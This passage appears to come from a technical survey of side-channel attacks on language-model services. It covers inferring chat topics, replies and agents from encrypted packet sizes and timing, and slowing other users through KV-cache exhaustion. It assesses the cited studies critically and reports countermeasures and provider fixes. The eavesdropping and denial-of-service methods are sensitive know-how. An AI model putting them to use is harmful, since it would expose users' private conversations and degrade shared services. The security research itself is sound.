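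Services from OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, leaked token lengths at the time. Weiss and colleagues proposed padding, or adding meaningless text to each message so that its size no longer matches the token's length. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models, began adding text of random length in March 2024.

### Why predictable text arrives faster

Padding doesn't change when a message arrives. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that arrival times leak information too, because many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The main model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own, and the process repeats. Checking five tokens takes the main model about as long as generating one, because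 fetching the model's weights takes up most of each decode step.

Suppose the small model takes 2 milliseconds to draft each token and the main model takes 20 to check the draft. A round with five drafted tokens then takes 30 milliseconds. If the main model accepts all five, the user gets a token every 6 milliseconds on average. If it rejects the first, the user gets only one token for the 30 milliseconds. The small model can easily continue "1, 2, 3, 4" but not a list of random numbers, so a reply that counts upward arrives faster than a list of random numbers of the same length.

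Carlini and Nasr looked for this effect in three releases of OpenAI's GPT-4. The effect grew as the company made the model cheaper to run. The June 2023 version answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. A preview version from the following winter answered easy requests 10 percent faster than hard ones, and the GPT-4 Turbo release of April 2024 answered them twice as fast.

The first tests were closed-world, meaning that every recording belonged to one of a fixed set of known classes. The simulated user asked for either the first 50 numbers or 50 random numbers, and the observer had to identify which. With GPT-3.5, the observer was right 94.7 percent of the time. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, timing alone gave a rate of only 60 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Packet sizes showed how many tokens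 each packet contained, and correcting for this raised the rate to 100 percent.

An eavesdropper would gain little from telling counting apart from random numbers. More realistic tests used the ChatGPT website and both kinds of information. After one message, the observer could tell medical questions from programming questions 79 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 82 percent with GPT-4o, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The observer also identified the reply's language from ten options 49 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 48 percent with GPT-4o, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

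An observer also has to keep the recordings up to date. Over a month, attacks trained on the first day kept working against Claude, gradually lost accuracy against GPT-4, and suddenly dropped to chance against GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

### Speculative decoding also changes packet sizes

If a service sends all the tokens from one round together, accepted drafts make larger packets. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used the resulting pattern of sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the recordings and tested it on five new recordings per question. The tests covered four drafting methods at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model varies its replies:

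| Method | Source of the drafted tokens | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A searchable store of past conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from the model's earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. Accuracy usually fell at the higher temperature because the same question then produced more varied replies. Accuracy for REST hardly changed, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its unusually stable drafting patterns.

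The attack is much less accurate if the observer hasn't recorded the exact question. When the researchers rephrased the test questions, the best accuracy fell to 40 percent for REST, 20 percent for BiLD and 18.8 percent for LADE. In a harder test, they trained the classifier on questions about 50 common diseases, chosen without reference to the users' questions. They counted a guess as correct even if it only named a disease with similar symptoms. The classifier was right 23 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random guesses under the same rule.

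Packet sizes were far more informative than timing on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. With EAGLE at temperature 0.3, the classifier identified 77.6 percent of questions from packet sizes but only 14.4 percent from the gaps between packets. Under heavy load, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4 percent, while accuracy from sizes stayed the same. But the researchers simulated the load by changing the timings, so accuracy from sizes was almost guaranteed not to change.

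Padding every token to the same length doesn't remove this leak, because a packet of four tokens is still larger than a packet of one. The attack still identified more than half the questions with this padding in place.

### What the total time of a reply reveals

If the service doesn't stream its replies, the observer can still measure the total reply time, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used reply time in *Time Will Tell* to infer which language a translation service was translating into.

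Their attack relies on a bias in how models split text into tokens. Common English words are often single tokens, whereas the same models may cut words in less common languages into many pieces. The observer estimates the number of tokens from the reply time and calculates

token density = bytes in the reply ÷ tokens in the reply

Suppose a model generates a token every 20 milliseconds and two replies are both 600 bytes long. One takes 4 seconds, so it has about 200 tokens and 3 bytes per token. The other takes 8 seconds and has 1.5 bytes per token, which suggests it is in a different language. The observer also compares the reply's length with the original text's, because some languages use more bytes to express the same thing.

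Tower is a translation model with ten target languages. With exact token counts from 50 requests by the same user, the observer guessed the target language correctly 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 48 percent from a single request. The observer always identified Chinese, Russian and Korean, but sometimes confused French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. Times measured over a network worked about as well as exact counts (83.2 percent).

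The same method can reveal a classifier's verdict if the model also explains its decision. In one task, Google's Gemma 2 judged whether two arguments were similar, and it wrote longer explanations when they were not. Across 12 tasks with two possible verdicts, an observer could infer the verdict from the length of the explanation 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Developers often put sample answers in the prompt, and samples that exaggerated the model's usual difference in explanation length raised the rate to about 79 percent. In a test with such samples on OpenAI's servers, the observer correctly inferred GPT-4o's verdict from the reply time in 74.7 percent of cases.

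That observer knew the task, had an account, and sent test requests every minute to measure how busy the service was. On the researchers' own servers, the model processed one request at a time. Continuous batching would make reply times less regular.

### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from general traffic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer website Quora, once each. They did this with 28 models from major providers, using the streaming APIs, and recorded the size and arrival time of each encrypted record. They added extra spaces to the prompts to make every request unique,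 so that prefix caching would not distort the timing.

They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recordings. They used 20 of the 100 versions only for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise new phrasings.

Precision here is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or summarise the trade-off in one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and random guessing would score about 50 on their test. The table gives the best score for some of the 28 models:

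| Model | Size only | Time only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, from DeepSeek | 99.4% | 65.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For the most exposed models, whose services sent one token per message, size contained nearly all the useful information and adding timing didn't help. Anthropic and Google sent several tokens at once, which obscures the size of each token, and timing mattered as much as size or more. Combining size and timing helped most for Claude 3 Haiku, scoring 11 points higher than either alone.

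McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 percent, but in their detailed results only 12 did, and 17 scored above 97 percent.

### Finding one conversation in ten thousand

About half the conversations in the test were about money laundering. In real traffic, such conversations are rare, and false alarms become much more important. The table applies one hypothetical classifier to both situations. It catches half the conversations on the topic and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others:

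| | Test set | Traffic at 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about the topic | 2,000 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 2,343 | 1,000,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,000 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 2 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.8% | 4.8% |

A classifier that looks almost perfect in the test would be wrong about 19 of every 20 conversations it flags in use. To reach 90 percent precision at this ratio while catching half the target conversations, it could wrongly flag only about one in 180,000 of the others.

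McDonald and Bar Or projected each classifier's precision for traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation. These figures are projections, unlike the measured scores in the earlier table. Projected precision is 100 percent for 20 of the 28 models when the classifier catches 5 percent of the target conversations, for 17 models when it catches 20 percent, and for eight when it catches half. Microsoft's announcement of the findings, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government or internet provider "could reliably identify users" who ask about particular sensitive topics.

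The test was too small to support that conclusion. For four models, the projected precision at 50 percent recall is 10.5 percent. A single false alarm among 2,343 questions, a fifth of the 11,716, would produce this figure, since it equals 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 conversations (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5 percent). A projection of 100 percent therefore apparently means that the classifier raised no false alarms on about 2,343 questions. By the usual statistical standard, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 780, which would put precision below 4 percent. Even a test with no false alarms on all 11,716 questions could not rule out a precision of 16 percent.

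McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the figures conservatively, and Microsoft also states that they are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. The precision in mass surveillance is unknown and could be high for the eight most exposed models, but showing that would require hundreds of thousands of other conversations.

The choice of questions may also have made the task easier, because the 100 versions were all close variations on one question and the replies were probably much alike. Few of the Quora questions were probably about financial crime, and a classifier that recognises short explanations of the law might also flag questions about tax fraud. The experiment covered one topic and used single questions instead of long conversations.

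But a determined observer would have some advantages over the researchers. In an extended test with 121,111 recordings of GPT-4o, all three classifiers improved with more training data. An observer could also wait for several suspicious conversations from the same person. If false alarms were independent, the hypothetical classifier above would wrongly flag both of two given conversations only once in a million times. False alarms wouldn't be fully independent, because someone who often asks innocent questions about banking law could trigger the same error repeatedly.

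### Padding, grouping and added packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures. They measured padding on Microsoft's live Azure service by recording traffic with and without it, and simulated the other two by altering their recordings. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly exposed and hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
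|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Inserting fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the data |

Random padding does not change the timing of the messages or hide their number from an observer. The added lengths also partly average out over a long reply, so the total size remains informative.

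Grouping tokens worked better for most other models, and groups of five or more removed most of the leak in the simulations. Live services that grouped tokens still leaked more than the simulations suggested. The attack scored 99 percent against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 83.5 percent against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. Companies probably group tokens to reduce network traffic or screen updates, not as a defence.

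Fake packets lowered the size-only score of xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90 to 72 percent but barely changed that of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Scores based on timing fell by 3 to 8 points for most models.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds a field of random text to each streamed message. Azure copied this method, and Mistral uses a similar one. Other providers declined to act or never replied. The scores for the 28 models all predate these changes.

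Microsoft says that its fix reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. That judgement is reasonable for mass surveillance, even though the drop in the attack's score, from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, seems small. Among the 28 models, those with scores of 90 to 93.4 percent had a projected precision of at most 2.3 percent when the classifier caught at least a tenth of the target conversations.

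The risk is different for someone already under suspicion. GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4 percent in the main experiment, without padding. The projections for that model imply that a classifier catching half the target conversations would wrongly flag about 1.2 percent of the others. If one in 20 of a person's conversations were about the topic, about two flags in three would be correct, which an employer or a police force could find useful.

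Stronger padding adds more data. Wei and colleagues found that padding each packet's contents to a constant 1,024 bytes made their attack no better than guessing but increased the amount of text sent 230-fold. That figure excludes the fixed wrapping around each token. DeepSeek's API adds 264 bytes of wrapping, and with those included, total traffic would grow only about fivefold. Adding up to 48 random bytes reduced the attack on LADE and BiLD almost to chance, but the observer could still identify 27 to 34 percent of questions with REST. Sending the tokens from 20 rounds together still let the observer identify 52 percent of questions with REST, and it made users wait longer for each piece of text.

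To hide timing, Carlini and Nasr propose sending messages at a constant rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. At one message every 10 milliseconds, users would notice almost no delay, but traffic would increase by 50 to 300 percent. At one every 80 milliseconds, traffic would increase by less than 10 percent, and tokens would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average.

Users can also protect themselves to some extent. Microsoft suggests avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks, using a virtual private network (VPN) and turning off streaming. A VPN hides the destination from the local network, but someone watching the connection beyond the VPN may still see the pattern of timing and sizes. Turning off streaming prevents Whisper Leak but not attacks that use total reply time.

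### NetEcho and the limits of a provider's padding

A provider's padding protects only its own connection. Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot on OpenAI's API. OpenAI sends padded messages to the company's server, which removes the padding and streams the reply to the patient one token at a time. Someone on the patient's Wi-Fi then sees the full sequence of token lengths. Zhang, Wu and colleagues identified this problem in a survey of seven common ways to deploy a model. The only one with a full defence was the providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which sent padded packets several thousand bytes long.

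They tested the rest by training classifiers to sort conversations into ten topics. The table gives the accuracy for questions about legal clauses, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time:

| Traffic | From the number of tokens arriving together | With character lengths as well |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | 10.1% | 80.7% |
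| A developer's chatbot running on GPT-4o | 10.5% | 89.2% |

In simulations, padding reduced accuracy to about the level shown in the middle column. This would make the topic unrecognisable with GPT-4o, but with DeepSeek's models, which generate several tokens per step, the observer would still be right about half the time. Fake packets had little effect in most tests until they made up a substantial share of the traffic. With one fake packet for every real one, accuracy fell to between 12 and 39 percent.

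Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe OpenAI's API as unpadded, although OpenAI had added random text to its streamed responses in August 2025, two months before the paper appeared. They may have recorded their traffic earlier, so the 80.7 percent may not reflect the effect of OpenAI's fix.

The NetEcho attack tries to reconstruct both the prompt and the reply. The attacker first sends thousands of similar questions to the same application and stores the conversations with their traffic patterns. When the victim's traffic arrives, the program looks up the stored conversations with the most similar patterns. A language model then writes a reply on the same subject, using only tokens whose lengths match the recorded traffic. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker submits the guesses to the application, keeps those whose traffic is closest to the victim's, and repeats the process three times.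 Sending the initial questions to commercial services cost about $40, and 1,200 recoveries took about 150 hours of GPU time.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95 percent, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50 percent similar to the original. The medical prompts followed a fixed questionnaire, so the stored examples already scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the victim's prompt, where 1 is identical. The full attack scored between 0.94 and 0.96, so using the traffic barely improved the match.

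The results for legal replies are more convincing. On a character-by-character measure, the attack raised the score from 0.42 for the stored examples to 0.86 for the chatbot built on GPT-4o, where every token's length was visible. It reached only 0.49 for OpenAI's API, which sent about two tokens per packet. For legal prompts, the score rose from 0.31 to about 0.45, which is still a poor reconstruction. NetEcho can recover much of a reply's wording in a narrow, predictable field if the observer can see individual token lengths and has practised on the same application.

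Microsoft's own test of Azure seems to be the only published before-and-after measurement of a fix in commercial use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026) still cites the original results of Weiss and colleagues and of Whisper Leak as evidence that encrypted chat traffic is informative. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), which mainly studies how to identify models and agents' tasks, argues that a defence has to reshape the whole traffic pattern, because attackers can combine sizes, timing and bursts. Sending messages of constant size at a constant rate would do this for most of the reply. An observer could still tell roughly how long the reply was from when the messages stopped, unless the service also padded its total length.

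## Identifying models and agents from traffic patterns

Agents often pause while they wait for a search engine or a program to finish, and different tasks produce different sequences of pauses. Padding can hide the length of each token but not these pauses, so an observer may be able to tell which agent someone is using, or what kind of work it is doing, without recovering any text.

### How an agent's plan appears in its traffic

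An agent alternates between calling a model and using tools. Suppose an agent on someone's laptop answers a question by reading a web page:

| What the agent does | What a network observer sees |
|---|---|
| Sends the question to the model | A small upload and a short reply |
| Searches the web | More traffic to and from the model provider |
| Opens a page | An address lookup and a download from a new server |
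| Sends the page's text to the model | A much larger upload, then a pause during prefill |
| Writes the answer | A long stream of small packets |

The second and third rows are based on recordings of Claude Code by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*. During a search, the agent exchanged traffic mostly with the model provider, which ran the search for it. Opening a page added traffic for the lookup and the download.

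If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the observer can't see its tool calls, only their effect on the traffic between the user and the provider. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) gives several examples from ChatGPT. An agent that draws pictures first sent a written description, then paused, then sent a large burst of data. An agent that makes diagrams paused for a long time, and then the user's browser sent several requests. A conversation without tools produced a fairly even flow of traffic.

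### Recognising agents on ChatGPT

Zhang, Deng and colleagues built an attack called AgentPrint to recognise 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people publish with their own instructions, files and tools. They wrote about 150 prompts for each GPT, partly by asking it what it could do. An automated browser then held the conversations on the live service while another program recorded the encrypted packets, producing 7,311 recordings.

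They divided each recording into 1,800 equal time slots, counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction in every slot, and trained a neural network on the counts. They scored the network by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the average over the 50 agents, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Only traffic with ChatGPT | All traffic during the conversation |
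|---|---|---|
| The 50 agents only (closed-world) | 0.824 | 0.866 |
| Other agents included | 0.812 | 0.848 |

The second column includes traffic to other websites. Part of the improvement depends on the user's behaviour, because the automated browser followed a link half the time when the reply contained one.

Including unmonitored agents barely lowered the scores, but the test had only 428 recordings of them, about one for every 17 recordings of monitored agents. Someone watching ordinary ChatGPT users would probably see far more conversations with unmonitored agents, or with no agent, and so get many more false alarms. The researchers also left out agents that behave like plain ChatGPT and text-only replies under 500 characters. Some of their choices made the task harder, such as giving similar agents identical prompts.

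A random 80 percent of each agent's recordings went into the training set and 10 percent into the test set, and the rest were used to tune the network. The prompts were distinct, so the network could not succeed just by recognising a repeated question. But the same three machines in Singapore made all the recordings, and the random split put recordings from the same machines in both the training and test sets. The scores therefore don't show how well the attack would work on another connection or after OpenAI changed its service.

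### From agents to their users

Knowing which agent someone uses can reveal personal information about them. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,432 GPTs based on their names and descriptions. It flagged 110 as GPTs whose use would directly reveal something about the user's health, 159 for religion and 25 for political orientation.

They also tried to infer occupation from the set of agents a person uses. They linked each agent to the work activities it could help with, and used a US government database to link those activities to 12 groups of occupations. They then tested the method on simulated users, whose working days and choice of agents came from language models, and on 49 people who ranked the agents they would use at work. The table compares the results with a guesser who ignores the agents and always names the largest groups:

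| | Simulated users | Survey participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first guess | 41.2% | 46.3% |
| Always naming the largest group | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Right within three guesses | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Always naming the three largest groups | 51.7% | 67.3% |

The paper emphasises the three-guess results, but for the survey participants these are hardly better than the results of guessing managers, technologists and clerks every time. The first guesses are better evidence that a person's choice of agents reveals something about their job. The simulated users in the table all had occupations in which language models are relatively useful, and the three-guess figure fell to 58.9 percent when all 923 occupations were included.

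The researchers took the survey participants' stated preferences and added errors at the rate expected from AgentPrint. They did not record the participants' traffic, so inferring a real person's occupation from their traffic remains untested end to end.

### Recognising the model

Models differ in how quickly they generate tokens, how they split text into tokens and how they write. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, proposed using the intervals between tokens to identify a model. These intervals are most informative when the user connects through a gateway or another company's app, because otherwise an observer can often learn the provider from the address on the packets.

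Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested model identification on a larger scale in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, published in September 2026. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, which gave 60,000 recorded chats. The prompts covered six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. A classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy according to the abstract, but 95.7 percent according to the detailed results. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

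Timing was not the main reason for this success. Timing features alone gave 66.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.8 percent for packet sizes and 94.2 percent for bursts (runs of consecutive packets in one direction). Removing the timing features from the full set did not change the average.

The classifier may have partly recognised the serving software's messages instead of the model's behaviour. The smallest burst was nearly the same size in every reply from a given model, but had eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that extra data from the server, such as a record at the end of a reply, could explain this. If so, a provider might remove much of the signal by making this data the same size for every model.

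The classifier could also distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, one of which had further training in science. With 20 candidate models instead of ten, it was still right 92.2 percent of the time. In a separate test, adding instructions before and after the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, so an observer would need training data that resembles real use of the service.

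### Recognising the kind of prompt and the agents' task

The same study tried to identify the category of a prompt and the task of a team of agents. The abstract reports 2,838 team runs, while the methods section says the researchers kept 3,970, a difference the paper doesn't explain. Its headline accuracy figures are also higher than those in the detailed results:

| What the classifier identifies | Headline accuracy | Detailed results | Guessing |
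|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 97.7% | 95.7% | 10% |
| Category of prompt | 76.7% | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Task of an agent team | up to 90.7% | 85.3% or 86.0% | 10% |

The detailed figure for prompts uses only the traffic from the model to the user. The size of the upload alone gave 51.7 percent, because summary requests included the text to be summarised, which made them much longer than the others. An observer could use that clue, but it reflects these 60 prompts more than summary requests in general.

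Each team had two to five agents and worked on one of ten kinds of task, such as bargaining, fixing software or analysing contracts. In one layout, every agent could talk to every other, and in the second, a central planner coordinated them. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents. The table gives the figure for the first layout, followed by the figure for the second.

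To find out how much the sequence of work reveals, the researchers removed all features based on packet sizes and data volume, keeping only those describing timing, direction, pauses and progress through the run. Accuracy fell to 54.0 percent without a planner and 58.7 percent with one, still more than five times the rate for guessing. Padding each packet to a constant size would therefore probably not hide the task. However, the test doesn't fully simulate padding, because a long message also takes more packets and more time to send, which the remaining features can reflect.

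The classifier identified the task from only one agent's traffic 66.5 percent of the time without a planner and 78.0 percent of the time with one. Its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when the researchers trained it on one team layout and tested it on the other.

The most useful features included the amount of data agents sent to the model, especially early in the run. Six of the ten task types came from separate public datasets, each of which may have its own standard wording and length. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise the datasets. If so, it would do worse on a company's own bug reports or contracts.

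### What the split and the setting do to the scores

When researchers repeat each prompt 100 times, splitting recordings of the same prompt between the training and test sets can greatly inflate accuracy. If 80 recordings of "Implement binary search in Python" are in the training set and 20 in the test set, a classifier can recognise that request without learning anything about code requests in general. Pouryousef and colleagues avoided this in their detailed results by keeping all recordings of a prompt together, training on 48 prompts and testing on the other 12. They did the same with the agents' tasks.

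This makes the lower figures in the table more trustworthy than the headline figures, but the 60,000 recordings cover only 60 prompts. If the classifier tends to get all the repeats of a prompt right or all of them wrong, the standard error of the 67.4 percent figure is about 6 points (√(0.674 × 0.326 ÷ 60)). Using ten models doesn't reduce this much, because they all answered the same prompts.

The setting also favoured the observer. The ten models were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. All the agent teams used one 3-billion-parameter model, and the recording program captured their traffic inside the machine, so it included no network delays. On a commercial service, other customers' requests would change the pace of each reply. The researchers also cut the recordings at the known start and end of each run, and all the tests were closed-world.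 A real observer would have to find the runs in a continuous stream of traffic and reject everything else.

### The experience with website fingerprinting

Researchers have worked for much longer on the similar problem of identifying the websites people visit through Tor, a network that hides their destinations. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, describe an earlier experiment by Cherubin and colleagues with real Tor users' traffic. Accuracy was substantially lower than in the laboratory, and the attack worked only when the observer monitored a small set of sites. Laboratory recordings usually cover a single page visit on a steady connection, whereas real users open several pages at once. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about long, interactive sessions, which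 don't divide cleanly into separate page visits.

Shadbeh and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment exaggerated the fall because its classifier was trained on traffic from a different point in the network and with labels for whole sites instead of individual pages. They corrected both problems, used real users' traffic as the background, and achieved 95.6 percent precision and 92.2 percent recall with ten other page visits for every monitored one. The monitored visits still came from automated browsers, and the low ratio of other visits made high precision easier to achieve. With 1,000 other visits for every monitored one, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18 percent, assuming that nearly all the incorrect matches were false alarms from unmonitored pages.

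Accuracy will therefore probably fall sharply outside the laboratory for agents too. Shadbeh and colleagues also found that classifiers that ignore timing are more robust to network changes, so the results for agent teams that relied on timing and order need particular caution, because that traffic never crossed a network.

### Detecting unapproved agents at work

A company may want to use the same methods to find agents its staff run without permission, or to notice when an approved agent does something harmful. Li and colleagues collected their recordings for this purpose. They ran agents 3,114 times on cloud servers, using 20 tasks in five broad scenarios, and tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. The best method identified the scenario 72.7 percent of the time. They also used eight of the methods to classify individual steps into 47 groups, with accuracy between 35.5 and 46.2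 percent. Always answering "search" would have been right 25 percent of the time. These scores may be somewhat high, because the runs were split at random and every task appeared in both the training and test sets.

Only 20 of the 209 test runs were harmful, so a method that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4 percent accurate. All 13 methods correctly classified more than 90 percent of runs as harmful or harmless, but seven missed more than half of the harmful ones. Several caught nearly all attacks on websites but no requests to write malicious code, which produce much the same traffic as ordinary programming. One of the better methods caught 17 of the 20 harmful runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a method with those rates would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

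Unlike an eavesdropper, a company can install software on its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* favours this approach because traffic analysis requires a place to capture the traffic and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. Even then, traffic analysis gives only a probable answer and doesn't identify the program or the user. The paper's Windows detector looks for programs that connect to known model services and combines this with other evidence, such as configuration files. In a small test with 12 artificial agents, it found every agent in most runs and did not flag otherwise identical programs that contacted a non-AI service. Two simpler rules, based only on the pattern of processes and connections, flagged all of these non-AI programs.

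## Slowing or altering the service for other users

A customer can slow the service for others by using up shared memory or cache space and, with some designs, can change the text others receive. Researchers have shown this on their own test servers, but none of the experiments below deliberately slowed or changed another customer's replies on a commercial service. Two related measurements come from live services. One estimated memory use from response times, and the other checked how often OpenAI's model gives different replies to the same request.

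### Prompts that force long replies

The oldest approach is to make the model write as much as possible, using prompts that delay the stop token. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reported delays seven to ten times longer than normal. But the long reply goes to the attacker, and it is less clear that other users have to wait.

To measure how much attack requests slow the service for other users, researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on vLLM with one 48-gigabyte GPU and batches of 16 requests. Between half and three quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an existing attack that traps a model in repetition. Other users' first tokens arrived only 3 to 5.7 percent later, and the gap between their tokens grew by about 5 milliseconds, or 7 percent.

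Continuous batching explains the small effect. An endless reply occupies one place in the batch, while the other places become free as shorter requests finish. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit for the average extra wait:

extra wait ≤ prefill time of the attacker's prompt ÷ places in the batch

If prefill takes 100 milliseconds and the batch has 16 places, each attacking request adds at most about 6 milliseconds, however long its reply is. This limit holds only while the service has spare places and memory. *Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* notes that, under continuous batching, long replies that stay in the active batch for many steps can still delay short ones.

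### What happens when memory runs out

Every token of a reply adds to the KV cache, so long replies gradually fill the GPU's memory. Wang and colleagues distinguish three states of vLLM's scheduler.

While memory is free, waiting requests enter as soon as there is a place in the batch. When memory runs short, the queue can stall, because the scheduler considers requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. Suppose 10 blocks of memory are free, the first request in the queue needs 12, and the next two need 3 and 2. Both smaller requests would fit, but neither can start until the running requests release two more blocks.

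The third state begins when the running requests themselves need more memory than the GPU has. vLLM then removes the request it admitted most recently, deletes its stored results and puts it at the front of the queue. When that request resumes, the model has to reprocess its prompt and all the text already generated for it. If memory stays close to full, vLLM keeps removing requests and recomputing their results.

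In Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack, the attacker first uses long replies to fill the memory, then sends smaller requests to keep it near the limit. Small requests are enough because one more 16-token block can force the system to recompute thousands of tokens for another user. But an attacker who uses too much memory may have their own requests removed, since those are often the newest, so they need to know how full the memory is.

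### Estimating memory use from the gaps between tokens

The attacker can't see the server's memory, but can estimate its use from the inter-token latency of their own replies. In each decode step, the GPU reads the stored keys and values of every running request. The time for a step is therefore roughly

step time ≈ stored data of all running requests ÷ memory speed + fixed time

On a GPU that reads 1.5 trillion bytes a second, 15 gigabytes of stored data adds 10 milliseconds to every step. All users in the batch wait for the same step, so the gaps the attacker sees between tokens depend on all tenants' combined memory use.

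On the test server, memory use accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the gaps when one request was running and 98 percent when 16 were running. However, at most 9 percent of the cache was in use during those measurements. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort memory use into ten levels, which was right 87 percent of the time. An attacker would need streamed replies and would have to train such a classifier on a rented machine with the same model and type of GPU.

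The researchers then tested the classifier on an industry partner's live service, which ran a model based on Qwen3-235B. For safety, they only took measurements and did not attack the service. A classifier trained on one copy of the model was right 77 percent of the time on that copy and 68 percent when a gateway alternated between two copies. This is good evidence that a customer can roughly tell how busy a commercial service is, but weaker evidence that timing could guide an attack there. Memory use in the two-copy test never rose above 63 percent, and the attack depends on accurate estimates near the memory limit.

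### Measured slowdowns and costs

The main experiments used vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings on a single GPU. The table gives other users' average wait for the first token and, in brackets, the price of the attacker's tokens. ExtendAttack is an older method that makes a model do needless reasoning, and the last column combines it with Fill and Squeeze.

| Model | No attack | Strongest older attack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
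|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.80 s ($0.80) | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 35.95 s ($0.42) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 104.50 s ($0.46) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s ($0.85) | 5.31 s ($0.95) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

The slowdown of 75 to 742 times in the paper's abstract is for plain prompts on the first two models. On the third, plain prompts delayed the first token by a factor of 68, less than the strongest older attack did. The combined attack reached a factor of about 800 on Gemma. The abstract also gives a cost reduction of 30 to 40 percent. Compared with the strongest older attack, the combined attack was 48 percent cheaper on Qwen, 32 percent cheaper on Gemma and slightly more expensive on the DeepSeek model.

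A few very long waits account for much of the average. With plain prompts on Qwen, the slowest 1 percent of requests waited about 400 seconds or more, which contributes four seconds to the 11-second average.

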